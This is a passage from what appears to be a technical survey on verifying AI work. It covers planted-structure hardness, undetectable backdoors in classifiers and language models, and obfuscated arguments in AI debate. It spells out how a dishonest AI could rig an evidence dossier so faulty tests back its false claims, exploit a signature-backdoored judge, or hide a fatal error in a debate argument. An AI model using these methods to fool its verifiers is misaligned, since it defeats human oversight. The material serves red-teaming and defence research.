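Adv(D) = max over f of (E_P[f] − E_Q[f]) / √Var_Q[f]

Adv(D) is the largest shift that planting causes in the average of any statistic of degree at most D, measured in units of that statistic's standard deviation without planting. In a graph, the number of links has degree 1 and the number of triangles has degree 3. Planting the clique of 200 shifts the average number of links by about 0.03 standard deviations. If Adv(D) stays small even for fairly large D, researchers take this as a sign that efficient detection is impossible.

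Samuel Hopkins turned this rule of thumb into a conjecture in his 2018 doctoral thesis. In one form, if the advantage stays bounded up to a degree somewhat above log n, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two distributions apart. In a broader form, which also covers slower algorithms, a bounded advantage up to degree D means that telling them apart takes time roughly n^D. Both forms require that the planted data have no preferred labelling of the vertices and that some random noise is added. The noise requirement excludes known exceptions such as Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations. Gaussian elimination can recognise a solvable system that no low-degree statistic can distinguish from a random one, but it fails when a few equations contain errors.

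Both forms are false. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, constructed noisy, symmetric graphs for which the advantage is exactly zero up to a degree close to n. Under the broader form, recognising such graphs should take nearly exponential time, but an algorithm based on error-correcting codes does it in n^(O(log n)) steps. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted the polynomial-time form with some help from OpenAI's GPT models. In Mao's graphs, any set of links no larger than a fixed power of log n behaves exactly like fair coin tosses. Yet a test from linear algebra recognises the graphs in time proportional to their size, even after a small fraction of the links has been replaced at random.

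These two counterexamples are built specially from algebraic codes, and neither gives a faster algorithm for planted clique. The theorems about particular families still hold. But the counterexamples remove the general reason for thinking that no efficient algorithm could do better than low-degree statistics. Buhai and colleagues still accept a small advantage as evidence of hardness, and Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture would have to exclude algebraic structure that survives noise. For a red team, Mao's graphs also show how much detection depends on the choice of test. A small sample of links looks perfectly random, but an auditor who knows the right test can find the pattern in one pass over the data.

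Cryptographers have begun to build on the planted clique conjecture. Ghosal and colleagues combined it with a second hardness assumption to construct public-key encryption. Their construction requires planted clique to resist algorithms that run in n^((log n)^α) time for some α between 0 and 1, which is somewhat more than polynomial. Other researchers have assumed that it resists every algorithm that runs in n^(o(log n)) steps, which is about the strongest assumption possible given the speed of exhaustive search. All such uses depend on the details of the random graph. Ghosal and colleagues mention that a polynomial-time attack broke an earlier encryption scheme that was inspired by planted clique but used a modified random graph.

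### Dense subgraphs and sparse principal components

A hidden structure can be looser than a clique. In the planted dense subgraph problem, the chosen vertices have more links among themselves than chance would produce, for instance between 75% of pairs instead of 50%. This is closer to real tampering, which can shift a pattern without making it perfect.

Sparse principal component analysis applies the same idea to tables of measurements instead of graphs. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which data vary most. In the sparse version, the data are noise except for slightly greater variation along one hidden direction that involves only a few of the measurements. For example, a table might hold 10,000 measurements for each of several thousand patients, with a very slight tendency for 50 of the measurements to rise and fall together. Here too, there is a range in which the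 pattern is statistically detectable but no known efficient algorithm finds it, and one of the backdoors for machine-learning models depends on this gap.

Researchers have linked the three problems by reductions, which turn instances of one problem into instances of another. An efficient algorithm for certain versions of planted dense subgraph or sparse principal component analysis would therefore refute the planted clique conjecture or a close variant of it.

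### Hiding bad mortgages in financial products

Planted dense subgraphs also provide a detailed example of dishonest evidence. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) studies a bank that sells mortgage-based products and knows more about the mortgages than its buyers do.

The bank's mortgages fall into N classes, such as loans in one region to borrowers with similar credit scores. Some classes are "lemons", in which every mortgage defaults. In the other classes, each mortgage defaults with probability one half, an unrealistic figure that keeps the mathematics simple. The bank knows which classes are lemons, but the buyers know only roughly how many there could be. The bank creates M products, each containing D mortgages from different classes and paying a fixed sum unless too many default.

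Such products can protect buyers from a bank that knows more than they do. Suppose each product contains 400 mortgages and pays unless more than 230 default. Without lemons, about 200 default, with a standard deviation of 10, and the product fails about 0.1% of the time. If 2% of the classes are lemons and the bank mixes the mortgages at random, a typical product contains 8 lemons and fails about 0.4% of the time. The buyers therefore lose little, even though they can't identify the lemons.

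The bank can do better by choosing which mortgages go into each product. If it puts 80 lemons into one product, the expected number of defaults rises to 240 and the product fails about 86% of the time. If it does this to one product in twenty and spreads the remaining lemons over the others, the overall failure rate rises from 0.4% to about 4.5%, even though the total number of lemons is the same. Arora and colleagues call the rigged group of products a booby trap. It works because the number of defaults normally varies by only about √D, so adding a few multiples of √D lemons to a product is enough to push it over the limit.

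The products and classes can be drawn as two rows of vertices, with each product linked to the classes it draws on. Honest mixing gives a random graph. The trap is a dense subgraph, a set of products and a set of classes with too many links between them. Buyers can see the whole graph, because the model assumes that every transaction is public, but they may still miss the trap. With unlimited computation, a buyer could find it by going through every set of classes that might be the lemons and checking whether some group of products contains too many of them. Honest mixing almost never produces such a pattern, so a portfolio that passes this check is safe.

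Arora and colleagues assume that buyers limited to polynomial-time algorithms can't distinguish the honest graph from the rigged one for certain ranges of sizes. They checked this assumption against the methods known at the time, which include looking for pairs of products that share unusually many classes and counting short cycles in the graph. The trap has to be small enough that none of these methods detects it. The figures for 400 mortgages illustrate how little tampering is needed, but a trap of that size wouldn't necessarily stay hidden.

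How much buyers can lose depends on the product's design. With all-or-nothing payments, n lemon classes cost buyers much less than n units of value if the mixing is honest, but can cost much more than n if it is not. For products built out of other such products, dishonest mixing raises the loss from almost nothing to nearly the whole payment. More conventional products deduct losses gradually once defaults pass the limit. A trap still increases buyers' losses on these products, but never beyond the value of the lemons.

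The seller also has no simple way to prove its honesty, since nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that a graph contains no dense subgraph. If every mortgage in a lemon class defaults, buyers can identify the lemons afterwards and see where the bank put them. But if lemons are only somewhat worse, defaulting 65% of the time on average instead of 50%, the tampering may stay hidden even after all the outcomes are known. Arora and colleagues support this with a proof for a slightly different kind of random graph. Their results show what a bank could do, but they warn that it may be hard to test with historical data whether any bank did it.

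### From mortgages to an AI's dossier

An AI that wants approval for a bad code change could use its evidence in the same way. Suppose it submits a dossier with thousands of claims about the software, such as that a particular function never deletes files. It supports each claim with hundreds of test results from a shared pool of test generators and simulated environments. A few of these sources are faulty and tend to report a pass whatever the code does. The verifier accepts a claim if enough of its tests pass.

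The claims then correspond to the financial products, the sources to the classes of mortgages, and the faulty sources to the lemons. An honest AI that picks sources at random spreads the faulty ones thinly, so they hardly affect any verdict. A dishonest AI concentrates them on the few false claims. Each result still looks ordinary on its own, and the share of faulty sources in the whole dossier is the same as with an honest AI. Only the full map of which source supports which claim shows the tampering.

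Correlated evidence is a problem even without a deliberate trap. Suppose ten independent pieces of evidence each have a 10% chance of being misleading. The chance that more than half of them are misleading is about 1 in 7,000. If all ten derive from the same source, the chance is 1 in 10. AISI treats this as a separate research problem because a judge can become overconfident when an AI supplies many pieces of evidence that only look independent. Some proofs about oversight by debate assume that the evidence is independent. Using several human judges doesn't necessarily help, since people tend to share biases.

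The comparison with mortgages assumes, among other things, that the AI knows about faults in the sources that the verifier cannot easily discover. If engineers can run each test generator on deliberately broken code, they may be able to identify the faulty generators directly. They can then look up which claims rely on those generators, just as buyers can trace the lemons after the defaults.

The hardness assumption also concerns random graphs, and real evidence is not random. Tests of a payment system come mostly from tools made for payment systems, so honest dossiers contain dense clusters too. These clusters could make a rigged one harder to notice, but they also mean that the hardness results do not apply directly. The broken encryption scheme shows that changing the distribution can make a hard problem easy. A dossier with a few dozen claims and sources is also small enough to search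 exhaustively, so computational hardness would not protect a cheat in that case.

Finally, the AI must be able to decide which sources support which claims. If the verifier assigns sources to claims using coin tosses that the AI can neither predict nor influence, the AI cannot concentrate the faulty sources. Arora and colleagues similarly suggest that banks could mix their mortgages using random numbers from a trusted public authority.

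A red team can try this strategy, as it can with other flaws that a prover builds into its own submission. It only has to know which sources are faulty and think of concentrating them.

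## Cryptographic backdoors that no efficient test detects

A red team cannot imitate a prover that holds a secret key, such as the string that one verifier always accepted. But that verifier was artificial, and the flaw was visible in its code. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that whoever trains a model can build a key into it, and that under standard hardness assumptions no efficient test can detect the key. Their theorems concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A judge that accepts or rejects submissions is a classifier.

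### The untrusted trainer

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank holds back some past applications and tests the finished model on them. This measures accuracy well, but a dishonest company can keep the model accurate and still build it so that a tiny change to any application, such as different final digits in the requested amount, turns a refusal into an approval. The company can then sell these changes to applicants.

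Formally, a backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms:

- Backdoor replaces the honest training algorithm, Train. It has access to the same data and outputs a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key k.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and outputs an altered input x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The two possible answers are +1 and −1, so the minus sign means the answer flips. The number γ limits how much Activate may change the input.

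A trainer could satisfy this definition with a crude trick, so the definition of undetectability does most of the work. Let h be the classifier that Train produces, and let T be a test that outputs 1 if it finds a model suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every data distribution and every efficient T,

|Pr[T(h̃) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

Here n is the security parameter, which sets the key length, and negl(n) is a negligible function of n. An efficient test that flags 1% of honest models therefore flags almost exactly 1% of backdoored ones. The definition is relative to a particular Train, so a backdoor that is undetectable in one kind of model can be obvious in another.

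In black-box undetectability, T may only submit inputs and see the answers, while in white-box undetectability T receives the complete model, including every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger because a tester with the weights can also run the model on any input.

Both versions imply that triggers are extremely rare in ordinary data. If they were common, the backdoored classifier would make more mistakes than the honest one, and measuring accuracy, which is an efficient test, would detect the difference. The bank's accuracy figure is therefore correct, but it doesn't measure how the classifier treats altered applications.

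### A model that checks signatures

The first construction works for any classifier whose inputs have room for a digital signature. The trainer generates a private and a public key and adds a signature check to the model. If one part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, the model gives whatever answer the signed part specifies. Otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer. The holder of the private key can obtain any answer by signing an input that specifies it.

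A tester who queries the model will see it differ from the original only on an input with a valid signature. Without the private key, finding such an input requires forging a signature, which no efficient algorithm can do except with negligible probability. The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist, since secure signatures can be built from them.

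Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler version that uses a secret pattern of n bits instead of signatures. An input triggers the backdoor if n simple checksums of its contents match the pattern. If the pattern is chosen at random, any given input matches it with probability 2^-n, but anyone who knows the pattern can make an input match by changing at most n of its numbers. However, an observer who collects enough altered inputs can work out the pattern and then alter other inputs to match it.

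Signatures make the backdoor what Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicable: seeing altered inputs, even for originals of the observer's choice, hardly improves an efficient observer's chance of producing a new one. The baseline is an observer who has only the model, since many classifiers can be fooled in other ways. If the bank finds a signed application in its records, it can prove that the model is faulty, but it still cannot sign another.

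Someone who reads the model's structure can see the signature check. It runs alongside the original classifier and ends in a switch that can override the classifier's answer, a structure unlike anything in the model without the backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes the check as easy to discover by inspecting the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to write the check for one signature scheme as a network of only four layers, which would look more natural, but they could not prove that this version is undetectable to someone who reads the network.

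Reading the weights reveals the public key but not the private one. An inspector can therefore learn that the model has a backdoor without being able to produce an input that activates it. Running time may also reveal the backdoor. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applied the method to image classification and found that it worked, but processing the signatures took considerable extra computation.

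### Hiding the key in random weights

To also fool someone who reads the model's weights, the trainer has to hide the key without adding visible structure. Goldwasser and colleagues did this for models whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training.

One such method is called random Fourier features. The trainer draws many random weight vectors g from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Each vector turns an input x into one feature,

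φ(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b))

where g·x is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and b is a random shift. Training only decides how much weight w each feature receives. The classifier then answers with the sign of w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x).

A malicious trainer draws the vectors g from a slightly different distribution. For a secret key k, the product g·k is always very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −1.5. Adding the key to an input therefore shifts every cosine by an odd number of half turns:

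φ(x + k) = cos(2π(g·x + b) + 2π g·k) ≈ −φ(x)

Every feature changes sign, so the sum and the classifier's answer also flip unless the sum was too close to zero. The trainer does everything else honestly, using the client's data and the prescribed program. Even a proof that the program ran correctly would not expose the backdoor unless it also covered the source of the random numbers.

The tampered vectors lie on thin parallel layers at right angles to k, an arrangement cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". Projecting the vectors onto k immediately reveals the gaps between the layers. When they are projected onto almost any other direction, the layers overlap and the vectors look like an ordinary Gaussian cloud. With hundreds or thousands of dimensions, there are far too many directions to try.

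The white-box guarantee assumes that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems involve finding or estimating its shortest vectors. Goldwasser and colleagues used an earlier proof that any efficient method for telling the layered vectors from ordinary ones would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for these problems on every lattice. The problems therefore need to be hard only in the worst case, whereas most cryptography has to assume average-case hardness. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems.

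The second white-box construction uses ReLU features, which equal g·x when it is positive and zero otherwise. The classifier answers +1 if the average of all features exceeds a threshold. A malicious trainer gives the vectors g slightly more variance along one secret direction that involves only a few of the input's numbers. Adding a multiple of this direction to an input spreads the products g·x more widely. Since ReLU sets negative values to zero, the average rises and can cross the threshold. This backdoor can only turn −1 into +1, which is enough for an attacker if +1 means "accept".

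Detecting the secret direction is an instance of sparse principal component analysis, so this guarantee depends on the planted clique conjecture. It is also weaker than the guarantee for Fourier features. Eggen and colleagues point out that a tester's advantage tends to zero as the network grows but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

Both white-box backdoors are replicable, because each alters an input by adding the key or a multiple of it. If the bank obtained the original and altered versions of one application, it could find the key by subtraction and then trigger the backdoor on any application.

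### Certificates of robustness

A classifier is robust if no small change to an input flips its answer. Developers would like to certify robustness instead of only testing for it. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to any certificate of robustness.

Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, and a malicious trainer has an undetectable backdoor for that method. The backdoored classifier then has an adversarial example near every input, yet no efficient test can tell it from a robust one. A certifier that approves 90% of the robust classifiers will also wrongly approve almost 90% of the backdoored ones. A certifier that never approves a backdoored classifier must also reject almost every robust one. This applies to any efficient certification method that has access only to the model, including methods not yet invented.

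With the signature construction, this argument applies to certifiers that only query the model. Garg and colleagues earlier used signatures to protect a classifier from adversarial examples, whereas this construction uses them to create adversarial examples that only one party can find. The argument does not apply to a certifier that reads the weights and rejects any model containing a signature check.

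Because the Fourier construction works even if the final step of training uses a method designed for robustness, it could extend the argument to certifiers that read the weights, but only if the honest models are robust to changes of the size that the backdoor uses. For inputs with d numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues estimated that natural adversarial examples need changes of size about √d, and that the backdoor needs far smaller ones. But Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with showing that an attacker without the key can efficiently outperform the key's holder in this construction. If so, the honest models are not robust to such changes, and a certifier would be right to refuse them.

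A short calculation shows a similar weakness in the ReLU construction. For an ordinary input of length 1, the average feature is about 0.40. With the largest extra variance the construction allows, adding the secret direction at length 2 raises the average to about 1.20. Adding almost any other direction at length 2 also raises it, to about 0.89, because the input gets longer. Someone without the key can therefore get much of the same effect, and only a threshold between 0.89 and 1.20 would distinguish the secret direction from most others.

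Undetectability alone therefore does not make a measured error rate misleading. If testers can find equally damaging inputs without the key, they will measure a high error rate for both honest and backdoored models, and a careful developer will use neither. The measured error rate can be low while the real one is high only if finding the damaging inputs without the key is also infeasible. The signature construction has this property even against a tester who reads the weights, but such a tester can see that the model contains a signature check.

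### Obfuscated networks and language models

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, constructed a backdoor that is both undetectable and non-replicable, even for a tester who sees the architecture and all the weights. It works in any neural network that its trainer obfuscates before release, provided that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two programs are the same size and behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart.

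The honest trainer must also obfuscate, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data, because otherwise the obfuscation itself would look suspicious. Among obfuscated networks, the argument about certificates also applies to certifiers that read every weight, because an honest network can be robust, while in a backdoored one only someone with the key can alter an input successfully.

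Kalavasis and colleagues extended the undetectability result to language models by assuming a way to hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking prompt. They left non-replicability for language models as an open problem. Bogdanov and colleagues say that obfuscation-based constructions are far from practical because they require too much computation.

Draguns and colleagues (2024) proved a different property for language models, showing that backdoors can be "unelicitable", meaning that no efficient adversary can find an input that triggers the hidden behaviour, even with full access to the weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, these backdoors are built by writing cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights, and they do not achieve full white-box undetectability. An inspector might therefore recognise that such a model is unusual, but a red team would still have no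 efficient way to make it misbehave.

None of these white-box theorems covers a language model trained in the ordinary way. The Fourier and ReLU proofs compare tampered weights with random numbers from a known distribution. In a language model, gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in all layers, and nobody can write down the distribution of the result, so a proof has nothing to compare the tampered weights with. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in the initial random weights could survive such training. Their white-box backdoors also require adding small amounts to numerical inputs, which text does not allow. The result for obfuscated language models does not apply either, because ordinary developers do not obfuscate their models in this sense.

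In *Backdoors in ML*, lecture notes for an MIT course, Alam and Saalmann (2026) ask whether a trainer can plant undetectable backdoors in any classifier or only in particular classes of classifier. The signature construction works for any classifier when testers can only query it, but the known proofs of undetectability against testers who read the weights still cover only particular classes.

### Image classifiers, deeper networks and poisoned data

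Three groups brought the white-box results closer to ordinary networks in 2026. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. On the CIFAR-10 image collection, the classifiers gave the attacker's chosen answer for more than 93% of the altered images. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12. Accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a customer who knew the original accuracy might notice the larger losses.

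Choudhary and colleagues also proved a guarantee based on sparse principal component analysis. It compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights, rather than with the original itself. Eggen and colleagues object that such noisy weights do not occur naturally. The theorem shows that no efficient reader can tell noise with a backdoor from noise alone, but a reader might still detect the noise and reject every model that has it.

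Eggen and colleagues avoided this artificial reference. They strengthened a direction that a trained network already used to separate two classes of images, and planted the key along it. The method worked on two common image architectures and withstood five standard defences, except when a defence made the model unusable. But the backdoor's undetectability is only a conjecture, because nobody knows the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces.

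Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger kind of undetectability for deep networks, under which even a tester with unlimited computation has only a small advantage. The first layer must be a frozen random table that compresses n input numbers into m, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The later layers can be trained freely, provided they never stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 would give a bound of about 0.1, so the proof does not completely rule out detection at realistic sizes, and an auditor who saw many models from the same trainer might accumulate evidence.

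Unlike the others, this key changes any input a lot when added to it but leaves the output almost the same. Honest networks of this kind also have pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, but finding one is infeasible if worst-case lattice problems are hard. These pairs are like collisions in a hash function, except that the malicious trainer chooses the key and the table together and so knows a collision from the start. A monitor that compares a network's outputs on new code and on an approved version could therefore miss a large change. But the key holder always has to add the same secret vector, so the altered code is not guaranteed to do anything useful.

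The trainer in all these constructions controls the weights or the random numbers. An attacker who can only poison the training data has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the model learns the rule from these examples, then the training procedure is an efficient way to learn it, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure. A rule that is infeasible to learn from examples therefore cannot enter the model through poisoned labels.

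Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules of the same form, one easy and one based on a cryptographic hardness assumption. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together for the easy rule, but both stayed at chance for the hard one. The theorem does not cover attackers who adapt the poisoned inputs to a secret key or who tamper with the random numbers. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which a red team that has never seen the backdoor in action lacks. A poisoned model can therefore still pass a red-team test.

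The guarantees differ in what they let the tester see and in what they assume:

| Result | What the tester may see | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Answers to queries; a reader sees the check but cannot find a trigger | Any classifier with room for a signature in its input | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | All weights and training data | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers |
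| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | All weights and training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU features | Planted clique is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Architecture and all weights | Networks obfuscated before release; for language models, also a way to hide messages in prompts | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Draguns and colleagues | All weights, but the guarantee only concerns finding a trigger | Transformers with cryptographic functions written into the weights | The built-in cryptography is secure |
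| Choudhary and colleagues | All weights | Trained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer and the limits described above | None for undetectability; worst-case lattice problems are hard for keeping others from finding collisions |

### A backdoored judge

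Suppose a company checks AI-written code with a judge trained by another firm, which planted a signature backdoor in it. The company's red team can only query the judge. The team knows which of its test submissions are harmful, and it finds that the judge accepts 2% of the harmful ones.

An honestly trained judge would have given almost exactly the same result. The 2% is correct for the red team's strategies, and the guarantee also covers searches the red team did not run. Without the key or a signed submission, no efficient prover can do noticeably better against this judge than against its honest counterpart. But a prover that can obtain signatures can get every harmful submission accepted. The signature can go in a part of the code that does not affect what the program does, such as a comment.

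The measured soundness error err(V, R) is 2%, but err(V, D) is 100% if the deployed AI can obtain signatures. The measured error gives no information about provers with access to the key, no matter how many queries the red team makes.

Other measured rates remain reliable because triggers almost never occur in ordinary or honest submissions. These rates include the judge's accuracy on ordinary submissions and its completeness, which is the share of honest submissions it accepts.

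If the red team can read the weights, it can find the signature check and reject the judge without measuring any error. This doesn't work if the judge belongs to a class with a white-box guarantee, such as obfuscated networks. Any efficient inspection of the weights, including by interpretability tools, then passes honest and backdoored judges at almost the same rate, so its result is uninformative too.

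The deployed AI does not need the key itself, because an accomplice could sign its submissions, although with a non-replicable backdoor the accomplice would have to sign each new one. With a replicable backdoor, the AI could work out the key from one altered input and its original. An AI that helps write its own judge's training code could also take the untrusted trainer's place. If all these parties are honest, D contains no prover with the key, and the measured error does not hide a planted backdoor.

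### A backdoored prover

A backdoor in the AI that supplies the evidence has different consequences. Suppose this AI is honest unless its instructions, or a document it reads, contain a trigger. Testers without the trigger see an honest model, so they can't use the rate at which they catch it cheating to estimate how it behaves when the trigger is present.

Multiplying an AI's measured rate of dishonesty by the verifier's measured error rate can underestimate the risk if the AI has a backdoor. If the AI submitted no dishonest work in 10,000 tests, its rate of dishonesty is probably below 0.03%, and if the verifier accepts 5% of the dishonest evidence that a red team produces, the combined risk appears to be below 0.0015% per task. But someone with the backdoor's trigger can raise the rate of dishonesty to 100%, and the risk on those tasks is then at least 5% if the AI's evidence is as convincing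 as the red team's.

The 5% could also be too low for the triggered AI, because the hidden behaviour might include a better way of cheating than any the red team found. Without knowing the trigger, the red team can still train a copy of the AI to cheat, and the copy might find an equally good strategy, but the backdoor theorems do not guarantee that it will.

If a verifier is statistically sound, its bound on false acceptance holds even when the prover has a backdoor whose trigger nobody ever finds. A backdoor in the verifier itself can break this guarantee, because the verifier being run is then not the one that was proved sound.

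## Obfuscated arguments in AI debate

In the schemes described so far, one AI submits evidence and a weaker verifier checks it. Debate adds a second AI, which is rewarded for exposing faults in the first one's argument. This opponent is in effect an automated red team that examines every claim, and it can be as capable as the AI it criticises. It can still fail because of computational hardness, since knowing that an argument is wrong is sometimes much easier than finding the wrong step.

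### Following one path through an argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AIs to argue before a human judge, who rewards whichever gave the most true and useful information. The complete case for an answer may be a huge tree of arguments, objections and replies, but a debate follows only one path through it. In recursive debate, one debater splits its claim into subclaims, the opponent picks one it considers false, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a statement simple enough for the judge to check. The proposal relies on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

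Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. It must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to the total, so at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, the debater splits that half in the same way, and after twenty rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and test that number.

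Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. But optimal play may require unlimited computation. In the example, the opponent has to know how many primes are in each half, and counting them is easy below a million but infeasible for numbers with hundreds of digits.

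### Debates about physics problems

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of AIs. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how two people who understood a problem argued in front of a judge who did not. One honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

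Free-form debates were far less reliable than this, even with intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, so the team made debaters continue on one specific claim in each round. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. For instance, "the iceberg's displacement" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air inside it, and a debater could choose whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

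To prevent this, the team introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no information about which part is now under attack, so it cannot adjust its definitions in response. An AI is easy to copy this way. In debates between people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could stand in for the copy.

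*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports on the next round of experiments. They accepted only judges who answered all five questions of a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges could reason well but still needed the debate. The new rules fixed most of the earlier problems, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such obfuscated arguments were possible for every physics question they were studying.

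A small example from logic shows how the method works. A debater wants to defend a false statement F. It picks some unrelated statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these two statements imply F, so one of them must be false. The first is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. The debater does not need to know which. It can split each statement again with a similar trick, giving four statements of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 statements, each with a 99.9% chance of being true. In a physics debate, the dishonest debater does this informally by choosing subclaims that sound relevant and would probably be true if its answer were right.

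An honest opponent can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about an honest argument. Honest arguments for the physics answers were also long, and an error in any step could undermine them. Two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano published had around 30 statements each, with less than half of the tree written out. At the ends of the branches, the debaters' probabilities were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%, so a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Most people cannot judge an unfamiliar physics claim that precisely.

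Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random steps would reveal a flaw. Such checks work if the argument is small, or so robust that only a large number of errors could make its conclusion false. Limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces what debate can settle from the complexity class PSPACE to the class MA. MA contains the problems whose "yes" answers all have proofs short enough for an efficient judge, who may toss coins, to check in full.

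The evidence consists mainly of worked examples, and nobody had systematically asked other physicists to look for the hidden errors. Later experiments with human debaters were more favorable to debate. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR AI, describes debates between competitive debaters, including half of New York University's debate team, before judges who had not read the story being debated. The judges did significantly better than when a single advocate argued to them, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. But the experiments covered only one domain, and a question about a story usually depends on a few passages that a debater can point to, which makes it much harder to spread an error over a thousand steps.

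### A composite number that nobody can factor

The clearest example of an obfuscated argument is about whether a number N is prime. N is RSA-2048, the 617-digit challenge number from the factoring trigger.

Both debaters can quickly find out that N is not prime. The Miller–Rabin test, a standard check for primality, applies some arithmetic to N and a randomly chosen number. A composite number passes one run with probability at most 1/4, so the chance that it passes fifty runs is less than 1 in 10^30. The test does not reveal any factors.

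The dishonest debater nevertheless claims that N is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 to √N into q intervals and states separately that each one contains no factor of N. If all q statements were true, N would be prime. Since N is the product of two different primes, exactly one of them is less than √N, so exactly one statement is false.

To win, the opponent has to point to the false statement. Suppose q = 10. A correct choice narrows the position of the smaller prime to a tenth of the range, which reveals about one of its digits. The dishonest debater then divides this interval into ten smaller ones, and a second correct choice reveals about one more digit. After some 309 correct choices, the opponent would have the whole prime, so anyone who could always choose correctly could factor N. An opponent who guesses has a one in ten chance of being right in the first round, and about a one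 in 10^309 chance of being right in every round. After a wrong guess, the debate continues with an interval that contains no factor, and the judge will eventually find that the dishonest debater was telling the truth about it.

Obfuscated arguments differ from the hidden strings and backdoors of the earlier sections, where a red team has no sign that anything is wrong. Here both debaters know that the argument contains a false step, but neither can find it. The dishonest debater needs no trapdoor and no more computing power than its opponent. An AI can therefore use a flaw that no efficient search can find, because it only has to write an argument that contains the flaw, without knowing where the flaw is.

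The cheat is in one respect easier to deal with than a backdoor, because a red team that plays the dishonest debater can try the strategy on numbers it knows to be composite, see that it wins, and report a high measured soundness error. The red team runs into difficulty when it has to play the honest side and convince a judge that a particular argument is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano do not expect factoring itself to cause trouble in practice. The honest debater can offer a proof that the primality test works, and may be able to persuade the judge that mathematicians would notice a mistake in it. Nobody, however, can search the intervals. In the physics debates, the two kinds of argument looked much more alike. An experienced physicist may sense that an opponent's approach is needlessly messy, but may not be able to give a layperson a reason that holds up in a debate.

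### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the opponent an easier task. The opponent estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, instead of having to find the false one. The first debater, the prover, gains only if it can identify where these estimates are wrong and in which direction.

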